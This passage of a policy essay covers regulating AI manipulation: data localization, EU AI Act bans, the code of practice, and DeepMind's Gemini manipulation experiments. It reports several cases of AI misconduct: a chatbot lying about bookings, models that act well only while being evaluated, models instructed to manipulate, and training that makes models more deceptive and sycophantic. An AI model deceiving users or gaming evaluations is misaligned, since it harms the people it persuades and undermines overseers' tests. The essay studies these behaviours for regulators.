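The main danger is that a developer would use the exempt data for other purposes. A record of which replies upset people could help OpenAI train a model to avoid upsetting them or to sell to them. A law could require developers to store the data separately, delete it by a deadline and undergo an audit of who used it. An auditor could check the access logs fairly easily, but checking the finished model would be harder.

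### State power and trade

Localization makes it easier for a government to get its own people's data, because the government can give orders to whoever runs the local servers. People faced this danger before chatbots existed. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo account to send a foreign website the government's instructions to the press about the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Yahoo's Chinese operation gave the police account information that helped identify him, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

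Apple's experience in China suggests how much a localization law can increase government access to personal data. To comply with China's Cybersecurity Law, Apple moved Chinese customers' iCloud data in 2018 to a service run by a state-owned company. The New York Times found from Apple's figures that the company gave Chinese authorities the contents of iCloud accounts in nine cases in the three years after the law took effect in 2017, and in none in the three years before. Nine is a small number, but a single case can cover several accounts, and Apple also moved the encryption keys to China.

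Storing data within a country doesn't necessarily stop foreign governments from getting it, either. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. If the EU made OpenAI store Europeans' chats in Europe, an American court could still demand them, and European police could get them more easily.

End-to-end encryption can't solve this, because a chatbot has to read a message to answer it. Deleting conversations quickly protects users better, since a company can't hand over what it no longer has, but a court can forbid deletion. In 2025 an American court made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. The order stayed in force for several months.

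Localization also makes trade more expensive, because companies have to duplicate their servers and some stop serving small markets. In 2014 the European think tank ECIPE estimated that the rules governments had passed or proposed would reduce GDP by amounts ranging from 0.1% in India to 1.7% in Vietnam. The OECD and the World Trade Organization estimated in 2025 that if every country completely closed its borders to data, world GDP would fall by 4.5% and exports by 8.5%. They estimated that opening borders with privacy safeguards would instead raise world GDP by about 1.8%.

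These figures all come from economic models rather than observed losses. The French privacy regulator, CNIL (2025), describes ECIPE's earlier estimate for the GDPR as exploratory and says nobody can yet measure the law's effect on the whole economy. The trade estimates also cover all kinds of data, including payrolls and factory records. A rule that applied only to behavioral data for AI would cost less, and even less if it allowed transfers to countries with similar protections.

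### Useful personalization

Some services depend on personal data much more than political persuasion seems to. Google researchers tested speech recognition with 432 people whose speech was hard to understand because of conditions such as cerebral palsy or ALS. Each person recorded at least 300 phrases. Standard speech recognition got 31% of the words wrong, while models adapted to each person's voice got 4.6% wrong. A ban on personalization could make a phone unusable for someone with impaired speech who controls it by voice.

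Kulik and Fletcher's 2016 review of 50 evaluations found that educational software that adapts to a student's answers typically raised test scores by 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 75th percentile. The gains were much smaller on standardized tests. This software mainly needs to know how a student did on earlier exercises, so a rule limiting it to course data would do little harm.

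The harm to health care is harder to measure. Martin and von Grafenstein quote a Scandinavian medical research group that said it spent more time on GDPR compliance than on research. They also cite a Finnish study which found that the GDPR itself didn't reduce research on medical registers, but a later national law did. The better evidence comes from the United States, where state privacy laws slowed hospitals' adoption of electronic medical technology and patients' health suffered.

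Processing data on the user's own device can preserve some of these benefits. In a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, the treatment group used an insulin pump that read their blood sugar from a sensor every few minutes and adjusted the dose automatically. The share of time their blood sugar stayed in the target range rose from 61% to 71%, or by more than two hours a day, while the control group's share didn't change. The pump calculates the dose itself, so it doesn't need to send the live readings to a company.

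Devices can also help train a shared model without sending out their records. In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, which a server combines. Google tried this in 2018 to predict the next word on its phone keyboard. The model did slightly better than one trained on a server, because it had learned from what people really typed.

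On-device processing has two drawbacks as a control on AI. The most capable models are too large for a phone, so a user who keeps her data on her phone has to accept a weaker assistant. The design also protects data from the company without limiting what the model does with it. Federated learning could teach a shared model which sales pitches work, even if no purchase record left anyone's phone. An assistant running on a user's phone could still use her bank balance to decide when to offer her a loan.

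## Would rules on conduct work better than limits on data or chips?

Rules on conduct address manipulation more precisely than limits on data or chips, but they are harder to enforce. A conduct rule forbids an AI system from manipulating people, regardless of the data or computing power used to build it. To enforce the rule, a regulator has to show how the system affected people's decisions, which is usually harder than finding out who bought a chip or a file.

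The largest persuasion experiment supports rules on conduct, since personal data made little difference to persuasion and a small model could persuade people about as well as a much larger one. Limits on personal data or chips would leave most of a model's persuasive power in place. A conduct rule could cover a chatbot that invents a deadline to sell a loan, whether it had read the customer's bank records or only her messages.

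### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a system breaks the main ban, Article 5(1)(a), only if it meets all of that article's conditions.

The ban applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work outside people's awareness, such as an image that flashes too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from feedback that rewarded them, like the chatbot that lied about bookings. The guidelines' examples of deception include a system that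 recognizes an evaluation and behaves well only until it ends. A provider can avoid the ban if the manipulation was incidental and the provider took suitable precautions.

The technique must also materially distort people's behavior, or be intended to. This means impairing their ability to make an informed decision so much that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. Regulators usually assess this for the average person in the targeted group, but they can assess it for a particular individual if the manipulation was highly personalized.

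Finally, the distorted behavior must cause significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or be reasonably likely to. Regulators consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. They also need a plausible causal link between the technique, the behavior and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists as a separate condition.

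A second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only when a system distorts behavior and causes significant harm, but it doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. Heavy debt can count as an economic situation, but loneliness doesn't.

The guidelines give a fairly clear example of a banned system, a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent. The agent that waits until evening to offer the television buyer a loan is a borderline case:

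| Condition | Companion app | Agent offering a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Uses emotional cues that make people dependent | Probably met if it hides why it chose that moment |
| Distortion | Encourages addiction-like use | Met only if the timing seriously impaired her judgment and she would otherwise have refused |
| Significant harm | May lead to suicidal behavior | Unlikely for a small, affordable loan, but likely for one that leaves her in lasting debt |

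The guidelines give a similar example of a manipulative technique, in which an advertiser secretly reads people's emotions to offer them expensive products when they are most likely to buy. But the agent's behavior is probably legal under this ban if the woman can easily repay the loan. If she is already deep in debt, the second ban might apply.

Even companion apps can be borderline. The guidelines allow humanlike design that makes people use an app more, as long as it isn't likely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. An acceptable app and one likely to cause such harm could look almost the same to an inspector who hadn't studied their users.

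National authorities enforce the bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the guidelines recommend interpreting the bans narrowly. No authority seems to have announced a case under the manipulation ban.

Since December 2, 2026, the act has also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. This ban should be easier to enforce because an inspector can often check such an app by looking at what it produces, while a manipulative sentence may look harmless until someone measures its effect on people.

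### What the code of practice requires

The AI Act also places duties on developers of the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet the safety duties. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

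The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. A chatbot that pushes ruinous loans on a few hundred poor people might break the ban but fall outside this definition. The definition might also cover a campaign that slightly shifts millions of voters, even if it doesn't seriously harm any one of them.

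A developer that follows the code has to:

1. Describe how its model could be used to manipulate people.
2. Test the model with state-of-the-art methods, trying as hard as a malicious user would and giving it the tools it will have in normal use.
3. Define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.
4. Release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin.
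5. Report the methods and results to the EU's AI Office, with at least five random samples from each relevant test.

Qualified outsiders must test the model too, unless the developer can't find any or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

The second requirement matters most for behavioral data. If an agent will read people's bank accounts and email, a test in which it knows nothing about those people doesn't match its normal use. But the code doesn't prescribe a particular test or define how much manipulation is too much, so each developer sets its own limit. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) wants the EU to name concrete threats to elections, such as personalized advertisements and fake voice calls that discourage people from voting.

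The duties apply only to models that pose a systemic risk, and the law presumes that models above a compute threshold do. The small Llama model in the persuasion experiment is far below that threshold, but the ban on manipulation still covers systems that use the model.

In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate the most advanced models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

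### How developers measure manipulation

Google DeepMind ran one of the most thorough tests on Gemini 3 Pro and included some of the results in the model's safety report. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India:

1. Participants rated a public policy, divided money between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements.
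2. About a third of them talked to a Gemini model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to one that had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. The rest read cards that favored one side.
3. Participants gave their view again and could then act on it, for example by signing a petition or investing a small bonus.
4. In the policy conversations, another model checked Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency.

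Gemini used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when not told to. In the policy experiments, however, it was about equally persuasive with and without that instruction, and in both cases it changed more beliefs than the cards did.

In finance, the version instructed to manipulate and the version without those instructions were both better than the cards at reversing people's preferences and getting them to invest their bonus. The manipulative version did better than the other only at strengthening preferences people already had. In health, the manipulative version reversed more preferences than the other version or the cards. The version without instructions to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences.

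Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict how much a model will influence people. Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with less persuasion, though they may not have caused it. Measuring changes of mind isn't enough either, because people may change their minds for good reasons. The comparison with cards also includes the ordinary benefits of a conversation, such as being able to ask questions. Comparing the two versions of Gemini isolates the effect of manipulation better, but the difference was often too small to detect.

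The results also varied by country, with India differing most, so a test on Americans may not predict what happens elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalized manipulation and vulnerable people to future research. They also couldn't ethically cause significant harm, which is part of the AI Act's test for banned manipulation.

Testing a model on another model is cheaper than testing it on people. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 persuaded another model to donate some of an imaginary $100 in 57% of conversations. But simulated people can give misleading results. Gemini used more manipulative tactics with them than with real people.

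Developers haven't always treated persuasion as a risk to measure before release. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the risks its safety framework tracks, and said it would handle the problem in other ways, such as its usage rules. OpenAI later signed the EU's code, which requires developers to assess the risk. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

The UK government's AI Security Institute helped run the largest persuasion experiment, which also checked whether the models' claims were accurate. Those checks make the experiment useful for detecting deception, but it mostly studied models that were already available.

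### Can anyone prove manipulation?

Critics of conduct rules argue that manipulation is too hard to define and prove. The Future of Privacy Forum finds "highly subjective elements" in the ban's conditions. Two inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether an emotional appeal impaired someone's judgment or just gave them a reason to care.

It is especially hard to prove that a chatbot changed one person's decision. Suppose a chatbot's false deadline raises the share of customers who take a loan from 10% to 14%, and deters nobody. Only 4 of every 14 borrowers, or about 29%, borrowed because of the deadline. Any particular borrower would probably have taken the loan anyway, so she would struggle to win a lawsuit. But if the chatbot made the offer to 100,000 people, the deadline caused about 4,000 extra loans.

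A regulator can rely on the second number. The guidelines borrow from consumer law, under which authorities need only show that a practice is likely to distort people's decisions. Companies often run the necessary experiments when they compare two versions of a product, so a right to see the results would make manipulation much easier to prove. A regulator would still have to show that the extra loans did serious harm.

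### Influence that builds up slowly

Another criticism is that slow influence may involve no single harmful act. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay on an early draft of the act, points out that people's behavior also changes their preferences. A system that learns what someone likes may change what she likes in the process, and many small nudges can add up to a large change in her life. The essay recommended that the act recognize harm to people's time and autonomy, and require informed consent for experiments that materially change behavior.

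Lawmakers partly addressed this criticism. The draft covered only subliminal techniques, while the final act also covers manipulative and deceptive ones, whether or not anyone intended the effect. Under the guidelines, regulators should consider cumulative effects, including psychological harm that builds up over time.

But they also require the effect on each individual to be significant. If an app wastes ten minutes a day for a million people, together they lose about 167,000 hours a day, but probably none of them suffers enough harm for the ban to apply. The same is true of a chatbot that slightly shifts millions of people's political views. A test before release is also unlikely to detect influence that takes months. That would require a long experiment on real users.

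### Offenders who ignore the law

A criminal gang or a hostile government won't follow a rule against manipulation. It can download an open-weight model, remove the safeguards and run it abroad. The ban covers open-source systems, and under the guidelines, providers are expected to prevent foreseeable misuse, but they can't take back a model that people have already copied.

Defenders of conduct rules can reply that fraud laws have the same problem and are still worth having. The companies with the most users also have staff, income and customers in Europe, so they have good reason to obey. McNeil reports that the Commission can interview their employees and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026).

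That reply works for large companies but not for the gang. A data-flow control has an advantage there because it doesn't depend on the offender obeying it. A broker can refuse to sell the gang a list of people in debt. The guidelines treat data protection as a complement to the ban, since more personal data makes harmful manipulation more likely.

### Limiting what developers train models to do

A middle course would be to ban developers from training models to persuade people or keep them engaged. Developers could still use a customer's data to answer her questions or to test for safety, but they couldn't reward a model for changing her mind, making her buy something or keeping her in the app. A regulator could enforce the ban without proving that anyone was harmed.

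There is some evidence that forbidding certain rewards in training would help. El and Zou's models became more deceptive when trained to win over simulated customers and voters. The main difficulty is deciding which rewards to forbid. A thumbs-up can mean that an answer was useful or merely flattering, and a purchase can mean that a shopping assistant found the right television or pressured the customer. A complete ban on rewarding persuasion would also affect an app that helps people quit smoking.

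A narrower rule could forbid rewarding a model for purchases, time spent and changes in political opinion, while allowing rewards for correct answers and completed tasks. It would have to cover more than changes to a model's weights, because a reward model can make a finished model more persuasive by choosing among its replies. A company could also try ten versions of a chatbot and release the one people use longest, even if it never used time spent as a reward in training.

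To enforce such a rule, an inspector would need to see:

- every signal that contributes to a model's reward, and how much weight it has
- the data that trained any reward model, including what counted as success
- the results of tests on users and the reasons for choosing one version over another
- the instructions and saved notes that tell a model how to influence its users

The code of practice provides only part of this. Developers have to give the AI Office the model's instructions, but only a high-level description of its training method and data. A developer might write "user feedback" in that description without disclosing that the feedback includes how long people stay.

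Inspectors could also test the reward model directly. They could give it pairs of replies that are identical except that one adds a false deadline. If the model usually scores the reply with the false deadline higher, the developer is rewarding manipulation, even if its documents claim otherwise. This test is inexpensive and needs no human participants, but it covers only the tricks that inspectors think to try. They would also have to repeat it whenever the developer changed the reward model.

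Restricting access to live behavioral data would do little to limit what models can already do, since most sycophancy seems to come from earlier stages of training and a simple instruction can make a model more persuasive.
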